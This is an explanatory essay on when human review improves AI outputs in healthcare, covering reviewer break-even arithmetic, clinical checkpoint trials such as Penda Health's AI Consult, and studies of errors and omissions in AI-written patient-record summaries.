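Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 95% right. A reviewer checks all 1,000 answers, correcting 40% of the errors but wrongly overturning 3% of the right answers. The reviewer fixes 20 of the 50 errors and spoils 28.5 of the 950 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15% despite the time spent on review.

Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. Review raises accuracy when:

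(1 − a) × c > a × f, or equivalently a < c / (c + f)

If a reviewer catches 40% of the AI's errors (c = 0.40) and overturns 3% of its right answers (f = 0.03), the break-even accuracy is 0.40 / 0.43, or about 93%. If the AI is more accurate than that, this reviewer makes the results worse. To improve on an AI that is 95% accurate, the reviewer would have to catch more than 57% of the errors or overturn fewer than 2.1% of the right answers.

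The table's last column shows how many times more harmful an AI error must be than a wrongly overturned answer for review to prevent as much harm as it causes.

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors fixed (per 1,000) | Right answers spoiled (per 1,000) | Accuracy with review | Break-even harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% | 0.3 |
| 90% | 40 | 27 | 91.3% | 0.7 |
| 93% | 28 | 27.9 | 93.0% | 1.0 |
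| 95% | 20 | 28.5 | 94.2% | 1.4 |
| 99% | 4 | 29.7 | 96.4% | 7.4 |

When the AI is right 95% of the time, review is worthwhile if an AI error does at least one and a half times as much harm as a wrong correction. At 99%, an AI error has to do more than seven times as much harm. The table assumes that reviewers are equally alert at both levels of accuracy. If they caught only 20% of errors instead of 40% because errors were rarer, the ratio at 99% would rise to about 15. Reviewers who expect few errors may also overturn fewer right answers, which would partly offset this rise.

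Review also takes time, about 33 hours for 1,000 answers at two minutes each. When the AI is 90% accurate, that produces 13 more right answers, so each additional right answer takes more than two and a half hours of review. That much time is reasonable for a cancer diagnosis but excessive for the format of a footnote.

The average harm of an error, like average accuracy, doesn't show whether a reviewer catches the grave errors. Suppose that 5 of the 50 errors at 95% accuracy are grave and do 50 units of harm each. The other 45 do one unit each, as does each correct answer that a reviewer spoils. Without review, the total harm is 295 units. A reviewer who catches 4 grave errors and 16 minor ones cuts it to 107.5, but one who catches 20 minor errors and no grave ones raises it to 303.5. Both reviewers catch 40% of the errors and end up with 94.15% accuracy.

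The best reply to the argument from average accuracy is that some errors do far more harm than others. A doctor may reliably stop a tenfold overdose while making many small decisions slightly worse, and her review would look harmful in a trial that measured only accuracy. But the gravest errors may be subtle ones that she doesn't recognise. She may also do grave harm by overturning a right answer, for instance by stopping a drug the patient needs. Hospitals therefore need to know which errors their reviewers catch.

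### Reviewing fewer things

Reviewers can check only the risky cases. Suppose a hospital can identify 100 of the 1,000 cases as risky, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. If the same reviewer checks only those, she fixes 12 errors and spoils 2.1 right answers. Accuracy rises to 96% with a tenth of the work. Checking the other 900 would fix 8 errors and spoil 26.4 right answers, which is why checking everything made the results worse.

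One way to choose cases for human review is by how confident the AI is. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which Pranav Rajpurkar, an associate professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, and colleagues tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The AI beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their average performance, because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure.

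Sending people the hard cases is not enough if they then copy the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, of which the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. People who saw the AI's top two answers did much better on the questions it got right, but no better on the ones it got wrong, where human review was most needed.

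People have something to add when they work separately from the AI. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study in which combining a clinician's diagnoses with a language model's gave more accurate results than either alone. Berger and colleagues note that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements often outperform both. Much of what people know may therefore get lost when they see the AI's answer before forming their own.

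Another option is to keep checkpoints for steps where a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some may have changed their minds about what they wanted, but they evidently don't approve everything automatically.

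In law, the obvious candidate is checking that each cited case exists. The lawyer can look each case up in a database, so she will almost never reject a real one by mistake. That makes f in the formula close to zero, and the check improves accuracy however good the AI is. Asking her to reconsider every paragraph of a sound brief is much more likely to do harm.

A checkpoint can also appear only when the person and the AI disagree, which researchers have tried in medicine. This avoids interrupting people when both are right, but someone has to reach an independent answer first, and the checkpoint never appears when both make the same mistake.

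## Whether checkpoints in clinical work catch errors

Reviewing fewer cases helps only if clinicians catch the errors in the cases they do review. Researchers have tested checkpoints at which doctors compare their opinion with an AI's, stop when the two disagree, or respond to a warning about their own notes. Most of these studies measured whether answers or records improved, but few counted how many of the AI's errors clinicians noticed.

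### Two opinions and a synthesis

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its opinion with the clinician's and write a synthesis. This was a table that listed each possible diagnosis, whether the clinician, the AI or both had proposed it, and the evidence for and against. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases in one of two ways:

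- **Answer-first (43 physicians):** they answered using conventional resources such as PubMed, then gave the AI the case and their answers. After reading its opinion and the synthesis, they had to keep or revise what they had written.
- **AI-first (27 physicians):** they read the AI's opinion before answering and could then look at the synthesis if they wanted to.

The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the answer-first group 82%, which is not a significant difference. Before seeing the AI, the answer-first group scored 75%, which served as the baseline. The AI alone averaged 87%, so neither group did better than the AI.

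The synthesis may have contributed little to the improvement. No group used the same AI without the synthesis, and the physicians who could skip it did at least as well as those who had to read it. The AI failed to produce a synthesis in 10% of answer-first cases. The answer-first group also had a second chance at each case, which can help even without AI.

Everett and colleagues compare their results with those of the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring. In that trial, physicians using ordinary GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than those without it, and they scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues conclude that their results differed because their AI was tailored for collaboration.

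This comparison is indirect, and the two trials differed in other ways. In the 2024 trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Everyone in the later trial watched a demonstration of how to paste the whole case into the system. Poor prompting was one proposed explanation for the disappointing result in 2024, so giving the AI the full case may account for much of the gain. A group that pasted each case into ordinary GPT-4 would have tested this.

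Averages also hide the cases in which the AI made things worse. The final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, were worth up to four points per case. After the answer-first physicians saw the AI's opinion, this score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). In total, they gained 102 points and lost 13. This is a net benefit unless the losses were much more serious than the gains, which the scores can't show because a lost point could mean either a wasted test or a dangerous delay.

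Nearly all participants (96% and 97% in the two groups) agreed that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. They answered this question only once, after all the cases, so the trial can't show whether they also felt more confident in the cases where their answers got worse.

### When the AI copies the clinician

A synthesis of the physician's and the AI's opinions is more informative if the two are independent. In the answer-first group, the AI received the physician's answers with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it didn't reliably do so.

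Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. The AI anchored on the physician's answers, as physicians can anchor on an AI's. When it had seen those answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had not, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a physician answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 85% correctly.

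| | Independent AI | AI that copies the physician half the time |
|---|---|---|
| How often they agree | 64% | 82% |
| How often they are right when they agree | 93% | 79% |
| Physician's errors that lead to a disagreement | 85% | 42.5% |

When a physician copies the AI's answer, the two agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. A checkpoint that appears only when they disagree will miss more than half of the physician's errors.

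Software could avoid this by sending the case to the AI separately and revealing neither opinion until both are complete. The AI-first order also keeps the AI's opinion independent, but not the physician's. Losing that independence did no visible harm in this trial. AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, probably because the AI was usually right. The answer-first order is more likely to help when the AI is wrong.

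### Errors that get past an independent answer

Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Bridging the experience gap*, randomly assigned 32 junior anaesthetists to work through 20 written scenarios with or without DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Those with AI followed the answer-first order, writing their own plan before they read the AI's advice and then revising the plan. To test this order, the researchers planted an error in the advice for five scenarios.

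The AI group scored higher for accuracy (86 out of 100, compared with 62) and safety (90 compared with 71). But they caught only 22 of 80 errors (27.5%), even though they had already thought about each case themselves. They caught 11 of 32 dosage errors, such as milligrams in place of micrograms, 9 of 32 failures to mention a serious contraindication, and 2 of 16 errors about how quickly a drug acts or wears off.

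No group saw the AI's advice before answering, so the trial can't show whether answering first helped them catch more errors. Yang and colleagues also report detection rates of about 90% for senior anaesthetists, but they worked without AI, so they had no AI errors to detect. At best, those figures show that the seniors didn't make the same mistakes themselves.

The junior anaesthetists may not have had much time to compare their own plans with the AI's. The AI group took 33.3 minutes and the group without AI took 33.8. If those are totals for all 20 scenarios, as the paper indicates, the AI group spent about 100 seconds per scenario writing a plan, consulting the AI and revising. An answer-first checkpoint works only if people put real effort into their first answer and then compare it with the AI's.

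### Prompts at the moment of disagreement

Reminding doctors of their responsibility might make them take that comparison more seriously. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 licensed physicians in China, in four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national medical licensing exam, rated their confidence and then saw advice from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could change their own.

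The groups differed only in what they read about responsibility. One group read that physicians had full responsibility, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. Physicians in a third group, called "dynamic", saw reminders of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group saw none of these messages.

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
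|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or about one more correct case in eight. Simply telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no difference. Confidence matched accuracy much less closely in the equal group than in the control group.

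Liu and Wu suggest that the reminders led to more careful checking, but physicians may instead have followed the AI more. Physicians in both the reminder group and the equal group agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the control group. The reminder and equal groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

Following the AI more cannot be the whole explanation, because the equal group also did this and did worse. The groups started with similar accuracy, so the physicians who saw reminders must have made better changes. They may have switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right, or kept their own more often when the AI was wrong. Careful checking could produce either result, but these physicians reported less mental effort than the control group, which would be unexpected if they were checking harder.

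Liu and Wu do not report how often the AI was right, so the result is hard to interpret. If the AI was right in nine of the ten cases, physicians who always followed it would have scored 90%, and the reminders worked mainly by making physicians more willing to accept its advice. If it was often wrong, a score of 71.7% would suggest that physicians judged well when to follow it. Separate figures for how often each group accepted right and wrong advice would distinguish between these explanations.

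The equal group's low score is puzzling under either explanation, because a strong model should do well on exam cases and following it more should have helped. The drop in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.07), so it may be due to chance. The result for the reminders also needs repeating before a hospital relies on it, since each group had only 24 physicians.

### An AI that checks the clinician

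In Kenya, researchers have followed Penda Health's checkpoint, AI Consult, from early use to a randomized trial with patients. Penda runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who are not physicians and have about three years of medical training. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to look for problems in the notes they write during a visit, and the clinician decides whether the AI is right.

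In the original version, clinicians clicked a button to ask for feedback. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians adopted 25 of these fully and 42 partly, so more than half made it into the final notes at least in part.

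Clinicians were less receptive to advice that could have made their notes safer. The reviewers had safety concerns about the original notes in 547 consultations, but judged that the AI's advice had reduced a risk in only 118. The same clinicians therefore relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Most of the harmful recommendations raised only minor concerns, and follow-up found no patients harmed by them.

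In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks the notes automatically at several points, including after the clinician enters a diagnosis or a treatment. A green tick means the AI found no problem, and a yellow bell means it has optional advice. A red warning opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

In early tests, the AI checked the notes only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda therefore had the AI check each part of the notes as soon as the clinician finished it.

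*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version of AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

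Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved. In the group without AI Consult, the system ran silently so the researchers could count the warnings it would have shown. The warnings made little difference at first, when 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. The rate later fell to 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the other.

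Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, which was not statistically significant. Penda then made the system faster and more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. After these changes, treatment errors fell by 12.7%. The study can't separate the effects of the system improvements and the coaching, but it shows that adding a compulsory warning is not enough.

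Clinicians who know that their managers count unresolved warnings may also learn to write notes that the AI won't flag. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their additional analysis, in which language models rated the notes. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The physicians' ratings are less exposed to this problem, but they are also based on the notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

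The coloured signals were informative but far from reliable, as the physicians' ratings show.

| AI's last signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

These physicians judged that a third of the visits with a green tick for treatment contained a treatment error. They often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

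### From better notes to healthier patients

Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt about a week later, but about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial designed to measure patient outcomes. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

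The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

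The adjustment may have reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The largest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. The plausible absolute difference ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The notes did improve. In 2,000 visits that physicians reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The gap between notes and outcomes may exist because most primary care patients get better anyway. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a smaller benefit.

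Another explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. Clinicians could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so a better written plan might partly be the AI's own text. The trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which suggests that clinicians changed at least some of what they prescribed.

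In the same trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 91.8% of the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers judged the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Even if every case of full compliance had been a mistake, at least 521 of the other 805 responses (65%) would have been unjustified in the panel's view. The main problem was therefore underreliance, meaning that clinicians often didn't fully act on sound advice from the checkpoint. The Pakistani trial with planted errors had the opposite problem.

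The panel may have been too harsh. Advice can be appropriate without being necessary, and a clinician with 11 minutes per patient may reasonably skip a recommended question or test. Clinicians also know things that the notes leave out, and the AI can overlook what the notes contain. In the earlier study, one clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient couldn't keep medicine down.

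These 1,000 warnings also don't show how many errors the AI missed, since the panel looked only at cases in which the AI had raised a warning. They do show that finding a likely error and getting a clinician to correct it are separate problems. The required click on a warning proves only that someone closed the window, but Penda's coaching seems to have helped get clinicians to correct errors.

### Errors on the way to the right diagnosis

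Most of the trials with written cases judged clinicians' final answers. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited the decisions made along the way, but it tested AI systems rather than clinicians at work. The researchers replayed 300 past or published cases in stages. At each stage, the AI saw only the information available by then, chose tests and treatments, and decided whether the patient could go home.

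Clinicians rated a sample of these sequences for potential harm. Many sequences that ended in an acceptable diagnosis still included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm: 55.2% of those based on heart patients at a Chinese hospital, 76.2% of those based on American hospital records, and 39.6% of those based on a set of teaching cases. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those sequences included a potentially harmful decision.

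The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action. An AI might fail to recommend a needed drug on the first day but correctly diagnose a heart attack by discharge. A doctor who reviewed only the final diagnosis would miss the omission. This is a strong reason to place checkpoints before urgent treatment decisions and before discharge, where 29% of the AI's decisions in the Chinese cases were potentially harmful.

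No patient received the recommended care, and staff in a real hospital might have caught the omissions, so these figures do not mean that AI systems would harm more than half of patients. Chen and colleagues did not test doctors the same way, so the audit can't show whether AI does better or worse than they do. The ratings also depend heavily on who makes them. In a pilot study, ten raters with clinical backgrounds agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether a decision was potentially harmful.

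The audit then tested what happens after someone rejects an AI's decision. The researchers continued each of 150 sequences from the AI's first error, using different kinds of feedback. One version told the AI only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. Another explained the problem, what to do instead and why.

| | Rejection only | Detailed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error fixed at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
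| Error fixed and next decision acceptable and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated risk within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A system that offers clinicians only "accept" and "reject" buttons would therefore leave most of these errors uncorrected. Detailed corrections worked far better but were more often followed by a new risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that the AI kept relying on a correction after the facts had changed. For example, a doctor might tell it to withhold a blood thinner until a scan rules out bleeding, and it might still withhold the drug after a clear scan. Someone should therefore check the next few decisions after a correction, as well as whether the original error is gone.

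The researchers had already located each error and prepared the detailed correction, whereas a clinician would have to notice the error unaided. If clinicians noticed 27.5% of errors, as the junior anaesthetists did, and their corrections worked 73.6% of the time, they would fix only about one error in five.

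## Whether summaries of patient records hide errors from clinicians

Clinicians can correct an AI's error only if they notice it, which is harder when they haven't read the original record. Hospitals now use AI to turn long records into discharge summaries, short histories for emergency doctors and answers to questions about a patient's past. A doctor who works from these outputs alone sees only what the AI selected.

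Researchers can measure the quality of a patient-record summary, whether readers catch its errors, and whether the patient's later treatment improves. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on another. A mostly accurate summary can still contain a mistake that every reader misses, and catching a mistake may not change the treatment if the doctor would have prescribed the right drug anyway. Most studies have measured only the quality of the summary.

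### How a summary can mislead

An AI summary can state something false, leave something out, or give one diagnosis more weight than the record supports. The false statements are often close to the truth. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a simulated record in which a doctor had raised a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, because the patient was tolerating it. The AI attributed the increase to worsening diabetes, although nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show this. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the summary described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate when a visit note had called it severe.

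An AI summary can also misrepresent when accurate information dates from. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, found that early versions of their system presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and old test results as if they came from the current visit. An old normal result mistaken for a current one could wrongly reassure a doctor. Giving the AI examples written by physicians made these mistakes much rarer but did not eliminate them.

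Misplaced emphasis in a summary often starts with a doctor's guess. Doctors write down several possible diagnoses before they know the cause, and if a summary keeps only one, the next doctor may stop looking for the others. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested how such guesses spread by inserting 24 tentative diagnoses into patients' records, which an AI then summarised. A clinician judged that 14 had no support in the record. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and five of the seven seemed likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. Because the insertions were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often guesses spread in practice.

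An invented case shows why omissions are the hardest errors to notice. A 66-year-old man spends five days in hospital with pneumonia. A scan of his chest confirms the infection. Four lines further down the report, the radiologist mentions a small lump in the other lung and asks for another scan in three months. An AI then drafts a summary for his family doctor, and it might make any of these mistakes:

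- **False statement:** it says that he is allergic to penicillin. The doctor has no record of an allergy, and the patient tells her that he has taken penicillin for years.
- **Misplaced emphasis:** it says that his breathlessness was probably due to heart failure, which a hospital doctor had considered only on the first day. She wonders why nobody examined his heart and looks up the notes.
- **Omission:** it says that a scan confirmed pneumonia, which cleared up with antibiotics, and doesn't mention the lump.

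The clinician can question the sentences about the false allergy and the doubtful heart failure, but nothing in the summary points to the lump. In that case, every sentence she reads is true and the patient feels well. She would find the lump only by going through the hospital's records, which the summary was supposed to spare her from doing.

Omissions seem to be more common than false statements. Kahl and colleagues had ten doctors at UC San Diego try a summary tool on recent patient records. In their comments on 147 summaries, the doctors mentioned missing information 46 times and false information five times. Kahl and colleagues also cite an analysis of 450 clinical notes that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

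The San Diego tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could read only a few notes at a time, and newer models can read far more. But some of the missing facts were in notes the tool had read. For example, one summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant. The doctors could report only the omissions they noticed, so the true number is probably higher than 46.

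### When doctors edit an AI's draft

Hospitals usually treat an AI summary as a draft that a doctor corrects before signing. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested such drafts at NYU Langone by comparing AI-written hospital courses for 100 general medicine admissions with the ones doctors had written.

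Ten residents (doctors in training) spent ten minutes reading a patient's record and then had three minutes to improve a hospital course (the written summary of a hospital stay). Eight attending physicians (the senior doctors responsible for patients' care) compared the edited versions in pairs. Neither the residents nor the attendings knew which version came from the AI.

Two attendings judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They found the AI versions more complete, but the doctors' versions had fewer false or mistaken statements in 26% of comparisons and more in 9.5%. They saw no difference in the other 64.5%. Most of the differences were slight, and the attendings attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

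William Small, the lead author, warned in Becker's Hospital Review that polished AI text can convince doctors it is correct. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The attendings never rated the unedited drafts, so nobody knows how many errors the residents removed from either version. The AI drafts may have contained more errors before editing.

The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text, which Small and colleagues take as a sign that the AI drafts were better. Most of that gap came from additions, which averaged 359 characters for the doctors' versions and 197 for the AI's. Residents deleted about the same amount from both. This fits the finding that the doctors' versions were less complete, but it is little help in judging whether the residents caught false statements.

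The tool, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, summarised each note and then summarised the summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. At least this cause of error should now be less common, because models that can read all the notes from a hospital stay at once don't need to summarise each one first.

François Grolleau and colleagues at Stanford studied AI-drafted discharge summaries in everyday use. For ten weeks in 2025, 11 doctors on a hospital ward received a new draft for each of their patients every morning. The doctors used some of the AI's text in 57% of the 384 discharges studied, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

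The doctors also gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They judged that 88 of the drafts could have done no harm even without editing, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm.

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the draft rated as moderately harmful. The draft mentioned that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the treatment was already complete and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent a different problem. Independent reviewers later concluded that the draft posed no risk.

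These error rates include only errors that the treating doctors noticed and reported. The study concluded that the omissions were "identifiable during physician review", but an omission that no doctor identified would not be in the data. Doctors commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use. If they tended to reject the worst drafts, the feedback makes the AI look better than it was.

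The missing details included competing diagnoses and doubts about the diagnosis, so a summary can point too firmly to one disease. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) attributes some omissions to events that happened after the AI wrote its overnight draft, test results stored outside the notes it read, and the AI's failure to recognise a detail as important. A line stating which notes the AI had read, and up to what time, would warn doctors that later events and results stored elsewhere could be missing, but it would not help with details the AI read and left out.

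A doctor who has treated someone for a week is more likely to notice what a summary leaves out. April Liang, a Stanford doctor who worked on the study, found the AI drafts especially useful for complex patients she had met shortly before they went home. In one case, the AI flagged anaemia that the patient's regular doctors needed to know about. But she would also be least likely to notice details missing from the drafts for patients she had just met.

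The doctors thought the drafts saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed a saving of at most three minutes. Their burnout scores fell during the pilot, although it had no comparison group.

### AI summaries compared with doctors' own

Doctors also leave things out and make mistakes, so an AI summary with errors may still be better than the one it replaces. Golchini and colleagues tested this with the "one-liner", a single sentence that sums up a patient's history and current complaint for emergency staff. At the University of California, San Francisco, 21 emergency physicians compared one-liners by GPT-4o with those the treating doctors had written for 99 visits, without knowing which were which.

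On a five-point scale, the AI averaged 4.18 for accuracy and the doctors averaged 3.40. The AI also scored higher for completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and usefulness. But reviewers preferred the AI's sentence in only 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, with 11 ties. Some reviewers preferred the doctor's sentence because it mentioned something that would change what they did next, such as unstable vital signs.

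The comparison favoured the AI because reviewers checked both sentences against the notes the AI had been given, whereas the treating doctor had also examined and talked to the patient. Anything the doctor learned at the bedside could therefore look unsupported. For this reason, Golchini and colleagues describe the AI's advantage as a likely upper limit. Only one reviewer judged each case. The study measured only the quality of the sentences, since nobody used them to treat a patient.

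Studies of longer summaries have been less favourable to AI. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. The AI summaries were about as correct as the doctors' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the AI's summary in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's in 95.5%. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI notes for passing patients to the next team scored 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety, and doctors' notes scored 4.50.

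| Type of summary | More complete | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital courses at NYU Langone, after editing | AI | Doctors |
| Emergency one-liners at UCSF | AI | AI |
| Discharge summaries at a Dutch hospital | Doctors | No clear difference |
| Emergency handoff notes | Doctors, slightly | Doctors |

These studies used different models, instructions and scales, so the table can't show which kind of summary suits AI best. It does show that omissions are not a special weakness of AI. In the simulated primary care records, when raters preferred the AI's summary, it was often because it left out less. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. At UCSF, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared 100 pairs of AI and physician summaries and found similar overall quality. The AI's summaries contained more errors,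 but on average those errors were no more harmful than the physicians'.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

A team from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory planted errors in draft replies to patients' online messages to see how many of the errors doctors would catch. Doctors review these drafts in the same way as summaries, and a draft, like a summary, can leave out the most important point.

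Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the experiment. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-written replies to fictitious patients and edited them as they saw fit. Four contained serious errors:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

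At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Fifteen missed the child's ketoacidosis. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Depending on the error, 35–45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 doctors edited the message but left the error in, for each error. Edits therefore don't prove that a doctor reviewed a draft carefully, and neither does the amount of editing at NYU Langone.

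The experiment had no group that wrote replies without a draft, so it can't show how many doctors would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis on their own. The patients weren't real, which may have made the doctors less careful. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Errors should be rarer in practice, so doctors may miss an even larger share of them.

Careful checking can also cancel out the time a draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that drew on 146,000 conversations and compared AI drafts with replies based on the work of real clinicians. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the message themselves.

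### Whether source links help

After its study of AI drafts, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note. The Stanford drafts also had links, and doctors reported no errors in them. Neither hospital tested whether the links helped doctors catch more mistakes.

Gao, Balu and colleagues tested a linked system more rigorously in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. Scout, developed at Duke University's health system, searches a patient's record and writes an answer in which each claim links to its source. For claims taken from notes, it also shows the relevant passage. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff from seven specialties each worked through ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone. A senior physician then scored the 200 results without knowing which had been produced with Scout.

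| | Record alone | Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes | 37.6% less (31.1% to 43.5%) |
| Accuracy (0–10) | – | – | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness (0–10) | – | – | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Relevance (0–10) | – | – | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

Gao and colleagues set out to show that Scout didn't lower quality by more than half a point, and they succeeded. Accuracy did not clearly improve. The gain in completeness suggests that the AI found things people missed when they searched the record themselves, but the trial was not planned to test for an improvement, so this result needs confirming.

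The main report doesn't include how often participants opened the links. The researchers told participants to check their work, in Scout or in the full record, so they probably opened the links more often than they would in ordinary use. No group used Scout without links, so the trial can't show whether the links helped.

Participants probably didn't have time to check everything. The researchers counted 187 separate claims in Scout's output for five patients, or about 37 per patient. If that was typical, a participant who spent all six minutes checking would have had less than ten seconds per claim, and the six minutes also included writing the request and waiting for the answer.

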